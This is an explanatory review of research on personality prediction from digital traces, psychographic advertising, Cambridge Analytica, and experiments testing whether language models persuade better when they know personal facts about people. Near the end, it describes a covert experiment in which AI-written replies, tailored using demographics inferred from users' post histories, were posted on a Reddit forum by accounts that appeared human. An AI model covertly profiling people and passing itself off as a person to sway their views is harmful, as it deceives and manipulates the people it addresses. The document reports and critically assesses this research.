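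Many of the useful Likes had no obvious connection to the trait they predicted. Liking curly fries, for instance, was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labeled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker signals, such as liking Britney Spears. Someone who wanted to keep a trait private would have trouble knowing which Likes to remove.

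*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), a study led by Wu Youyou, used 86,220 volunteers who had taken a 100-item personality questionnaire. Computer predictions from their Facebook Likes had an average correlation of 0.56 with their own scores, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge, the predictions were more accurate than a work colleague's judgment with 10 Likes, a friend's or roommate's with 70, a parent's or sibling's with 150, and a spouse's with 300. The average user had about 227 Likes.

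"More accurate" here meant closer to how people had described themselves on the questionnaire. The researchers had trained the computer on that task, while the friends filled in a short questionnaire about the person without any training. A friend may also know much that no personality test asks about, such as what the person is worried about this week. The computer's lead was also modest, since with a correlation of 0.56 it would put two people in the right order 69% of the time, compared with 66% for the friends, whose correlation was 0.49.

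Later reviews are less favorable. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis that found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five traits. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, reviewed 41 studies and concluded that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variation in personality, or a correlation of about 0.22. They also found that reported accuracy depended mainly on how rigorous a study was, rather than on the type of model or data.

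Weak predictions reduce the value of even a perfectly matched message. Suppose an advertiser has one ad for the more extraverted half of the population and another for the rest. With a correlation of 0.22, the model puts about 57% of people in the correct half, so 43% see the wrong ad. Random assignment would get 50% right. The model's gain is therefore about 7 of the 50 percentage points that perfect knowledge would add, or 14%. With a correlation of 0.40, the gain is about 26% of what perfect knowledge would add.

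### What matched advertisements achieved

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested the whole procedure in three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers targeted people through Likes typical of a trait, such as "Stargate" and "Computers" for introversion and "Making People Laugh" for extraversion.

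The largest campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. The researchers showed ads written for introverts and ads written for extraverts to both audiences. Adding up the published counts gives these results:

| | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad matched the audience | 1,576,505 | 238 | 15.1 |
| Ad didn't match | 1,553,488 | 152 | 9.8 |

The matched ads led to 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women, and the mismatched ads led to 9.8. This 54% relative gain is the basis of the well-known claim that personality matching increases purchases by up to 50%. The absolute gain was 5.3 purchases per 100,000, or about 0.005 percentage points, so the retailer had to show nearly 19,000 women a matched ad instead of a mismatched one to get one more purchase.

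Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The relative gain mattered to the retailer because it cut the advertising cost of a purchase from about £12.70 to £8. A political campaign needs to know the absolute gain. If matched ads won an extra 5.3 votes per 100,000 people, a campaign that reached a million voters would gain 53 votes. If ordinary ads persuaded 1% of those voters and matching increased that by 54%, the campaign would gain an extra 5,400 votes. We can't tell from the beauty campaign which of these is closer to the truth, since buying makeup is not much like changing a vote.

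The other two campaigns had smaller relative gains. One advertised a crossword app to people with high or low openness, and matched ads got 38% more clicks and 31% more installs. But the gain in installs came from people with low openness, since people with high openness installed the app at about the same rate whichever ad they saw. The other campaign advertised a puzzle game to an audience already known to be introverted. An ad about winding down after a hard day got 15% more installs than the company's usual ad about "intense action". The difference was about one more install for every 2,000 people reached.

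Matching seemed to have a large effect on purchases in the beauty campaign, but no detectable effect on clicks. This is a little odd, because someone moved by an ad would normally click on it. None of the campaigns had a control group that saw no ad, so we can't tell whether part of the advantage of matching came from mismatched ads putting people off.

### Who saw which advertisement

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in a 2018 letter that Facebook had not delivered the ads at random. Its system is designed to show each ad to the people most likely to respond. Among extraverts, for example, it might have shown the extraverted ad mostly to frequent shoppers and the introverted ad mostly to people who rarely buy anything. The matched ad would then have sold more even if its wording made no difference.

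Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their design does rule out the simpler explanations that one ad was better for everyone or that one audience was keener to buy, since neither would make ads do better when matched to their audience. The results also held after adjusting for age and, in the crossword campaign, also for gender.

But Facebook knows much more about its users than their age and gender. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in 181,890 *A/B tests*, which compare different ads without an ad-free control group. Its authors include Gordon and several employees of Meta, which owns Facebook. They compared the audiences using basic facts about users and 72 numbers that Meta's system uses to summarize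 each user. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. In 3,204 *lift tests*, which compare people eligible to see an ad with a random group from whom Meta withholds it, only 0.16% of the comparisons showed a difference that large.

The problem is therefore common, though its effect on this study is unknown. It could even have made matching look less effective, because Facebook would also have looked for the most promising buyers for the mismatched ads. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance when advertisers used the same budget, bidding, placement and targeting settings for every version, but only 20 real campaigns were set up this way. Repeating the beauty experiment with those settings would be a much better test than debating the original data.

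The wider evidence favors the skeptics. Perla and colleagues found that messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behavior. After they accounted for flaws in the studies, the combined effect of predicting personality and tailoring messages to it approached zero. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) reviewed 53 experiments on personalized advertising, a broader category, in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* Randhawa reports a small benefit in *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*. So ads may work better when they seem relevant to the viewer, even if personality is a poor guide to what will seem relevant.

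### What Cambridge Analytica had and what it could do

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that worked on Ted Cruz's and Donald Trump's 2016 US presidential campaigns. Its reputation rested on the kind of research described above, though the researchers who pioneered it were not part of the company. Kosinski never worked there, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

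The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University whose app paid people to take a personality test. The app collected data about them and, without their friends' permission, about their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the app had between 250,000 and 270,000 American users, so nearly all the people whose data it collected had never taken the test, and the company could only guess their personalities.

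The most useful official account of what the company did next is a letter that the UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, sent to Parliament in October 2020. Her office had seized the company's servers and read its internal messages. The company had combined the Facebook data with large amounts of commercially available data, mostly about American voters. It claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which Denham thought may have been an exaggeration.

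Denham found that the company mostly used well-known methods and widely available software. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of its own employees doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between what the company told clients and what it could do. Denham also found no evidence that the company had worked on the Brexit referendum, apart from some early inquiries about data from the UK Independence Party.

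The official findings do not support the claim that Cambridge Analytica had a uniquely powerful way of changing minds. That doesn't make the data collection harmless. The Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2019 that the company had deceived Facebook users, and taking people's data without permission is wrong even if the buyer can't do much with it.

Nobody knows how many votes it changed, because none of the investigations had a randomly chosen control group. Kosinski told Stanford that psychological targeting works as a tool of mass persuasion, but the evidence was the advertising experiments above, which had nothing to do with votes.

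A more recent study did look at targeted ads and voting in 2016, although it covered anonymous advertisers in general rather than Cambridge Analytica. *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) used an app that volunteers installed to record the ads they saw in the six weeks before the election. According to On Wisconsin, there were more than 10,000 volunteers, and those who saw ads discouraging people from voting were 1.9% less likely to vote. *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) reports a drop of about 14% among nonwhite voters in battleground-state counties with large minority populations, whom the ads had targeted most heavily.

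Those would be very large effects for online ads, and the study could not randomize who saw the ads. Advertisers and Facebook's system chose which volunteers saw them, perhaps partly based on traits that also make people less likely to vote. Kim and colleagues adjusted for age, income, education and ideology, but that may not be enough. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) compared similar adjustments with 15 randomized Facebook experiments. In half of them, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three.

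If the ads did reduce turnout, they did so with fairly crude targeting. Kim and colleagues report that advertisers used "Martin Luther King Jr." as a keyword to find nonwhite voters. That requires guessing someone's race and where they live, but not their personality.

### Whether different people need different messages

All targeting of this kind assumes that the best message for one person is not the best for another. Suppose half of a town's residents drive and half don't, and the tram campaign has three leaflets. These are the invented effects on support, in points:

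| Leaflet | Drivers | Non-drivers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey times | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Clean air | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Jobs | 1 | 5 | 3 |

If the campaign has printed only the leaflets on journey times and clean air, it should send everyone the one on journey times. Drivers respond three times as strongly as non-drivers, which might help it decide whom to contact first, but nobody needs a different leaflet. If it also has the leaflet on jobs, it can send that one to non-drivers and raise the average effect from 4 points to 5.5. In general,

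gain from targeting = E[maxₖ τₖ(x)] − maxₖ E[τₖ(x)]

where τₖ(x) is the average effect of message k on people with characteristics x. The gain is zero whenever the same message is best for everyone, however much people differ in other ways.

Political ads seem close to that case. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. They showed 34,000 Americans either campaign ads, drawn from a set of 49 real ones, or a car insurance ad. The campaign ads moved candidate ratings by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions could be due to chance.

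A small average can hide large effects that cancel out, for instance if an ad attracts Democrats and repels Republicans. Coppock and colleagues checked for this but found similarly small effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents, in battleground states and elsewhere, and for attack ads and positive ones. However, they did not sort people by personality, and both candidates were already very well known. Voters may differ more in how they respond to messages about an unfamiliar policy.

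*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023) tested targeting directly on policy issues. Tappin and colleagues tested a set of ads on one group of people and trained a machine-learning model to predict which ad would work best on whom. According to MIT Sloan, they then showed new participants the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or the ad the model predicted would work best for someone like them.

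When all the ads argued about the same policy, the targeted ads were at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives. This is much better evidence for targeting than the Facebook campaigns provide, because the researchers controlled who saw which ads and compared targeting with a strong single message. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they tested, and it was smaller when they used targeting to choose which policy each person saw ads about. The 70% is also a relative gain, so if the best single ad moved opinion by 2 points, targeting would move it by about 3.4.

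The researchers also varied how much the model knew about each person, from one characteristic to four. Ads chosen using several characteristics were no more effective than ads chosen using one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging* (Behl and Zarbock, 2025) identifies that one as party affiliation, which many American campaigns can get from public records or guess quite accurately. A larger study might have found a benefit from more personal data, since differences between small groups are hard to detect. Even so, most of the benefit seems to have come from testing the ads beforehand and knowing which party people supported.

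### What carries over to language models

The limits of the data apply to any persuader. If a person's Likes contain little information about their personality, a language model that reads the same Likes can't recover much more. Consistent with this, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 inferred personality from status updates about as well as earlier methods had, and Perla and colleagues found that the type of model made little difference. Digital traces also go out of date. Matz and colleagues suggest that liking "Game of Thrones" may have been a good sign of introversion in 2011 but a worse one after the show became widely popular.

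People differ only slightly in which message works best on them, which is an even harder limit on targeting. This may be why Behl and Zarbock found that messages GPT-4o tailored to people's political profiles were no more persuasive than its ordinary ones.

The beauty campaign used ten ads, and Tappin and colleagues could only choose from the ads they had already tested, but a language model can write a new message for every voter at almost no cost. With more messages to choose from, the best one for a particular person is more likely to differ from the best one for others, though with diminishing returns. If messages varied independently in how well they suited a particular person, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average for that person, compared with 1.5 for the best of 10. Messages from the same model on the same subject are likely to be much more alike than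 this assumes. Someone would also have to identify the best of the 100 for each person, and testing messages on people costs more than writing them.

The biggest difference is that a language model can talk with the person. Psychographic advertisers had to guess what someone cared about from a few Likes and then show them a sentence or two. A chatbot can ask what they care about, correct itself when it guesses wrong, and respond to specific objections unrelated to personality, such as a voter's worry that a new tram line will block access to their shop. The advertising studies provide little evidence of how much this helps, because the people who saw the ads couldn't reply.

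## Isolating what knowledge of the individual adds

A chatbot that knows someone's age, job and party may change their mind, but it might have done just as well without that information. To measure what the information adds, researchers have to compare the same model persuading people with and without it. Most of these comparisons show a small gain or none. The best-known result in favor of personalization is weaker than it first appeared, because its most important comparison was corrected in September 2026.

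### Three versions of one message

The most informative experiments have a third group, for whom the model gets false information. Suppose the tram campaign has a model write to a 68-year-old retired driver. In the generic version, the model knows nothing about her. In the accurate version, it knows her age and that she drives. In the false version, it has been given the profile of a 20-year-old student. Writing each version's name for its average persuasive effect,

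accurate − generic = (accurate − false) + (false − generic)

The left-hand side is what a persuader gains by collecting data. On the right, accurate − false measures how much the truth of the information matters, since the model tailors its message in both cases. The last term, false − generic, is the loss from tailoring a message to the wrong person.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran this test on 8,587 Americans with GPT-4, as it was in July 2023. The model wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. To tailor it, the model received between one and nine facts, such as age, occupation, religion and party. These are the effects in percentage points, compared with people who read no message:

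| Issue | Generic | Accurate | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| All four (weighted) | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the equation is −1.4 = 1.7 − 3.1. True information did 1.7 points better than false information, though that could be chance. Tailoring to a false profile lowered the result by 3.1 points, which is statistically clear. The overall loss of 1.4 points could also be chance, but the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8, so a gain of more than a point is unlikely. Each additional fact added 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

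It may seem odd that true information could make a message worse. One explanation Hackenburg and Margetts offer is that GPT-4 stereotypes people, and the invented leaflets from the discussion of microtargeting show how that could happen. Sending everyone the leaflet on journey times gained 4 points on average, and 6 among drivers. Non-drivers responded best to the leaflet on jobs, but a model might assume that people without cars care about the environment, and send them the leaflet on clean air, which added only 1. The average effect would then be (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 points, less than the campaign would get by ignoring the data. In general, the gain actually achieved is

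E[τ_k(x)(x)] − maxₖ E[τₖ(x)]

where k(x) is the message the model picks for someone with characteristics x. Perfect choices can't make this negative, but bad ones can.

Another explanation is that the best argument for a policy may have little to do with the reader. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with these critics that a null result from one model and one kind of prompt doesn't show that AI personalization can't work.

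### Matched ads against mismatched ads

Several of the positive results come from comparing a message that matches the reader with one that doesn't, which is closer to accurate − false than to accurate − generic. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments of this general kind with 1,788 people. In one, the researchers had GPT-3 write an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted participants were, the more they preferred the extraverted ad.

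Across the seven experiments, 20 of 33 such tests were statistically significant. But an extravert who prefers the lively ad to the quiet one might like an ordinary ad just as much as the lively one. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that mismatched messages putting people off could explain their results.

Only their last experiment included generic ads. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, based on that person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a personalized ad for Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. When they compared each person's answers to the two Rome ads, the difference was $58. There was no significant difference for the sneakers.

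The money was hypothetical, and the generic ads may have been a weak comparison. Their prompt specified only "a short ad", and the paper's generic example is about 70 words long, while its three personalized examples are about 95 to 120. Longer ads can mention more attractions. The tailoring also wasn't subtle. ChatGPT was instructed not to mention personality traits, but it still wrote an ad inviting the reader to enjoy "the extraverted side of life".

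In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite British political ads to suit people high or low in openness. About 800 people rated each model's ads. For every standard deviation of mismatch between the ad and the reader, persuasiveness ratings on a five-point scale fell by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's ads and 0.01 for GPT-3's. The GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants didn't see a neutral version, so the results don't show whether the rewritten ads are better than a campaign's existing ones. The researchers also estimate that better matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. But "persuaded" here means rating an ad above the middle of the scale, which doesn't show that the ad changed anyone's opinion or vote.

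A donation study from April 2026 shows why tests of tailoring need a generic version for comparison. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed each participant six short posts from cancer charities, some by GPT-4.5 and some by people. The accurately tailored posts took account of the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and the falsely tailored ones addressed someone who differed on all four. In the second of two experiments, people rated GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its accurately tailored posts 4.93 and its falsely tailored posts 4.55. Accurate tailoring added nothing and false tailoring lowered the ratings, but comparing only the two tailored versions would have suggested that tailoring works. The ratings in the first experiment followed much the same pattern.

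Ratings of the human-written posts depended much less on whether the tailoring was right. GPT-4.5 may have tailored its posts more heavily, so a mistake would lower their ratings more.

Participants could also divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. In the first experiment, with 658 people, accurately tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, accurately tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. Accurate tailoring therefore raised about a quarter of a cent more per post.

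That gain is statistically significant, but it is only weak evidence about GPT-4.5, because it averages over posts by the model and posts by people. The model's posts were also the same as in the first experiment, where accurate tailoring hadn't helped. The participants and the human writers had changed, and the writers were now writing for people like themselves. Caffier and colleagues found no clear sign that tailoring helped one kind of writer more than the other, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the new human posts, the new participants or chance.

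### What 64.4% means

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported the most widely cited result in favor of personalization. In the study, 900 Americans took part in ten-minute written debates with either GPT-4 or another person, each arguing a randomly assigned side. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. According to the team's 2024 working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, most debates took place between December 2023 and February 2024, so the model is now very old.

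GPT-4 with the six facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out cases where the two were equally persuasive. This doesn't mean that it persuaded 64.4% of people. The figure follows from the odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's view, which were 81.2% higher for people who debated the informed GPT-4 than for people who debated an uninformed person:

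1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

This measure compares pairs of participants, one who debated the informed GPT-4 and one who debated a person, and leaves out pairs in which the two opponents were equally persuasive. For example, if GPT-4 was more persuasive in 26 of 100 pairs, the person in 14, and neither in 60, GPT-4 would have won 26 of the 40 remaining pairs, or 65%. The figure could be that high even if most participants never changed their minds, and it would be 50% if GPT-4 and people were equally persuasive. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

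Part of that advantage may come from avoiding an effect seen in the other three conditions, where participants tended to move away from their opponent's position and toward the side they had been told to argue.

The 64.4% also doesn't measure what the six facts added, because it compares GPT-4 with the facts to people without them. GPT-4 without the facts had 21.9% higher odds than human opponents, a difference well within the range of chance. The two versions of GPT-4 need to be compared with each other, because luck could easily explain why only the informed version clearly beat people.

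Salvi and colleagues did make this comparison. They originally reported that the informed version was significantly better, with a P value of 0.04. (P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.) In September 2026, they published an *Author Correction* saying that they had made a calculation error and P was 0.07. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. By the conversion above, the informed GPT-4 would beat the uninformed one in about 60% of the pairs with a winner, but the true figure could plausibly be from 49% to 69%.

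After the correction, the best estimate is still that the facts gave a substantial benefit, and it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold. The result is therefore not evidence that the facts were useless. With only 150 debates in each condition, the facts had to raise the odds by about 53% to reach significance, so the experiment was very unlikely to detect a modest benefit.

The study did show that GPT-4 used the facts better than people did, or at least that people did not benefit from them. Human opponents who had the same six facts did slightly worse than those who didn't, though this could be chance.

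### Knowing a profile and answering a reason

A profile helps a persuader guess someone's reasons, but in a conversation the person can state them. A model might guess from the retired driver's profile that she worries about parking. If she can reply, she may say that the construction will cut her off from her sister's house for a year. Answering that concern is also a kind of tailoring, and the campaign can do it without buying any data.

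Most experiments test whether messages tailored to a person's profile persuade better than generic ones. In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against each participant's position, with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. The generic and tailored messages were about equally persuasive, and the researchers calculate that they would have detected a difference of about 1.5 points.

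To see what the tailoring changed, they also had GPT-4o reduce each text to a sentence stating its main argument, then compared the sentences. The tailored and generic messages differed noticeably in wording, but their main arguments were largely the same. This suited the researchers, who wanted to vary the approach without varying the quality of the argument. But it means their experiment mostly tested whether people prefer the same argument when it is worded for them, not whether a persuader gains by choosing a different argument for each person.

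In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models more useful information, including people's own reasons, and tried three ways of using it:

- They added the participant's initial opinion, and a written explanation of it, to the prompt.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with this information and nine demographic and political facts.
- They gave all of it to the reward model that chose between possible replies.

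The average gain from personalization was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. With so many participants, this is good evidence that personalization helps a little. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence helped about five times as much.

The comparison group also talked with a model, for an average of seven turns, so those participants could explain themselves during the conversation. The 0.43 points are therefore the value of having the information beforehand, on top of whatever the model learns during the conversation, and don't show that knowing people's reasons hardly matters.

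The election-denial study by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), *Dialogues on Democracy*, also can't show how much of the AI's effect came from answering the person's specific claim. Its participants were 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election. Each described a specific claim, and an AI then tried to refute it. One version tailored its case to information about the claim and another to the person's values. Both reduced belief more than a neutral conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and they didn't differ significantly from each other. Both versions answered the claim the person had made, so the comparison between them shows only that appealing to values added little to that.

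Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, had DeepSeek-V3 talk with 813 people in China about genetically modified food. Depending on the group, the model had the person's demographics, their view of how risky such food is, both, or neither. Attitudes improved in every group, but only the version with both did better than the version with neither. This was mainly true of people who already had a favorable view of the risks, who are not the people a persuader most needs to reach. With only about 200 people per group and several comparisons, one positive result could easily be luck.

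In the *Science* study, conversations were roughly 3 points more persuasive than single messages. This difference gives a rough idea of how much answering people's reasons could add to persuasion, but answering them can explain only part of it, because a conversation also lasts longer and usually contains more claims.

A better test would borrow the idea of false information by showing people replies written for someone else. The model would talk with one person, and the researchers would show its replies to a second person who had taken the same side for different reasons. The length and number of claims would be identical, so any difference in persuasion between the two would come from whether the replies answered what the person had said. Some replies would seem off the point to the second person, which might annoy them, so the researchers would need to pair people whose conversations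 were fairly similar.

### Why the results differ

These are the experiments with both a generic and an accurately personalized version:

| Study | Participants | What the model knew | Outcome | Gain over generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | 297 | One personality trait | Stated willingness to pay | $117 for a trip; unclear for sneakers |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic facts | Agreement after a debate | 48.7% higher odds; could be chance |
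| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One to nine facts | Opinion | −1.4 points; could be chance |
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 | Demographic and political facts | Opinion | None detected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 responses | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine facts | Opinion | 0.43 points |
| Caffier and colleagues | 658 and 642 | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of a 10-cent bonus | None, then 2.6 percentage points |
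| Xi and colleagues | 813 | Demographics, view of the risks, or both | Attitude to modified food | Only with both |

Much of the disagreement may just be a matter of sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of d points, an experiment needs about

n = 16σ²/d²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation left over after adjusting for initial opinions. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.9 with initial opinions, σ² is about 119. Detecting a gain of 2 points then takes about 480 people per group, and detecting one of 0.43 points takes about 10,000. If the true gain from personalization is usually that small, most of these experiments should find nothing, and a small one that does find something will greatly exaggerate it. The results in the table look a good deal like that.

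Chance probably doesn't fully explain the results, though. The clearest gain over a generic message was for a holiday, and people want different things from a weekend in Rome. An extravert might prefer the nightlife and someone else the museums. People may differ less in what persuades them to support sanctions on China, which would fit the finding that political ads affect most kinds of people about equally. Consumer ads may therefore be a poor guide to political persuasion.

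Personalization also has more room to help when the generic message is mediocre. Hackenburg and Margetts's generic prompt described GPT-4 as a political persuasion expert and told it to choose its arguments strategically, while the generic prompt for the trip to Rome only asked for an ad. A campaign should therefore compare personalized messages with the best generic message it can get.

Differences in the outcome measured are the hardest to judge. Matz and colleagues found stronger effects on ratings of ads than on what people said they would pay, and ratings can even favor ads that get less engagement. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran AI-written ads on Meta's platforms in Britain, tailored to women, men, young adults or older adults. The tailored ads didn't get significantly more likes, shares, comments or saves than a generic one, and some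 got fewer. In a separate survey, older adults expected their peers to prefer one style of tailoring, but it was the only style that significantly reduced engagement among older adults.

This was a small trial, with ads based on a single news article and a budget of €20 a day for each ad. Meta chose which users saw each ad, so the comparison wasn't truly random, and likes don't measure whether people changed their minds. Still, the result is another reason to be wary of studies that only ask people how persuasive a message seems.

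The kind of data probably matters most when one piece of it decides the outcome. In MindGames, o3 did far better when it could see what the bot knew and liked, because one wrong fact could make its attempt fail. An ordinary listener, by contrast, can ignore nine out of ten arguments for a tram line and still be swayed by the tenth, so knowing in advance which argument will work helps a persuader less.

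### Richer data

None of the models in the table knew much about anyone. A persuader with better data, which could include things people never put into words, might do better. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions that participants had chosen, and in half the conversations it received these measurements, either secretly or openly. Attitudes moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. When the sensing was secret, it also raised ratings of persuasiveness from 2.33 to 3.75 out of 7.

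These effects are large, but the study had only 24 participants, and the model that received the measurements was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It then asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68% of its replies instead of 92%. A more assertive chatbot might be more persuasive even without the measurements. In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues had varied the data and the instructions separately, but they judged only whether the replies seemed adapted to emotion, not whether they persuaded anyone. A group whose chatbot received the same instructions but another participant's heartbeat would have shown whether the person's own data made the difference.

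Long chat histories are a more practical worry, since many people have told a chatbot about their work, health and relationships over months. If these histories work like the data behind digital twins, their relevance will matter more than their length. A history in which the retired driver has complained about roadworks might help the tram campaign a lot, while one full of recipes might help very little.

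The same three versions would work as a test here: no history, the person's own history, and the history of someone else of the same age, sex and politics. If the stranger's history worked as well as the person's own, the model would have been using only the demographics.

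## Checking results outside paid experiments

Participants in paid experiments read what the persuader writes because they are paid to. Outside experiments, most people ignore it. There is much less evidence from real settings, but it suggests that models can persuade people who have asked to hear an argument, and that very few people want to argue with a campaign's chatbot.

### What earns a delta

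r/ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite strangers to argue against it. Posters who change their minds, even partly, reply to the person responsible with a *delta* (Δ) and say what persuaded them.

In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues studied about 20,000 of these discussions from 2013 to 2015, all between people. In the busier discussions, posters kept their original view about 70% of the time. When at least ten people challenged a post, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Challengers who exchanged some replies with the poster also succeeded more often, but after five rounds they had practically no chance.

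Tan and colleagues paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful reply to the same post that used similar vocabulary. The successful replies tended to be longer and calmer, included more links, and used more words that weren't in the original post. These are only correlations, but they fit the later finding that models persuade people by giving them a lot of information.

Predicting whose mind would change was much harder. People who read two posts, one from a poster who later gave a delta and one from a poster who didn't, could not tell which was which. The forum requires posters to explain their views in at least 500 characters, but a statistical model would have ranked such a pair correctly 54% of the time. Current language models may do better, but people's stated reasons seem to reveal little about how open they are to changing their minds.

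OpenAI has used a downloaded copy of the forum to test its models, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes one such test, in which contractors rated arguments by models and people. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of the human replies. This kind of test involves no deception, but it measures how persuasive raters find an argument, not whether the argument changes anyone's mind.

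### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested models on the live forum without telling anyone. They have stayed anonymous, but their write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the procedure:

1. A model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. For a *generic* reply, the models saw only the post. For a *personalized* reply, they also got the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. A version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the *community-style* replies.
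3. The system wrote 16 drafts, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content. An account that appeared to belong to a person then posted it, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
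|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| People (baseline) | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The intervals for personalized and generic replies overlap almost completely. The difference between them is 1.2 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −7 to 10 points if the three groups were about the same size. An experiment this small could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points, by the sample-size formula from the discussion of personalization, and detecting one of 1.2 points would take about 16,000 posts per group. So this result doesn't show whether knowing someone's demographics helps a little, as the largest controlled study found, or not at all.

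Every poster had already explained their reasons, and the models in all three groups could answer those reasons, so even the generic replies were somewhat personalized. The experiment therefore tested what five guessed demographic facts add once the persuader knows what the person thinks and why.

The community-style replies did about half as well as the generic ones, which is odd for a model trained on successful examples. But the training may not be the reason, because GPT-4o wrote all of the community-style replies, while the other two groups also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

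### How fair the comparison with people was

The researchers reported that the bots were three to six times as persuasive as people. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers set up the comparison.

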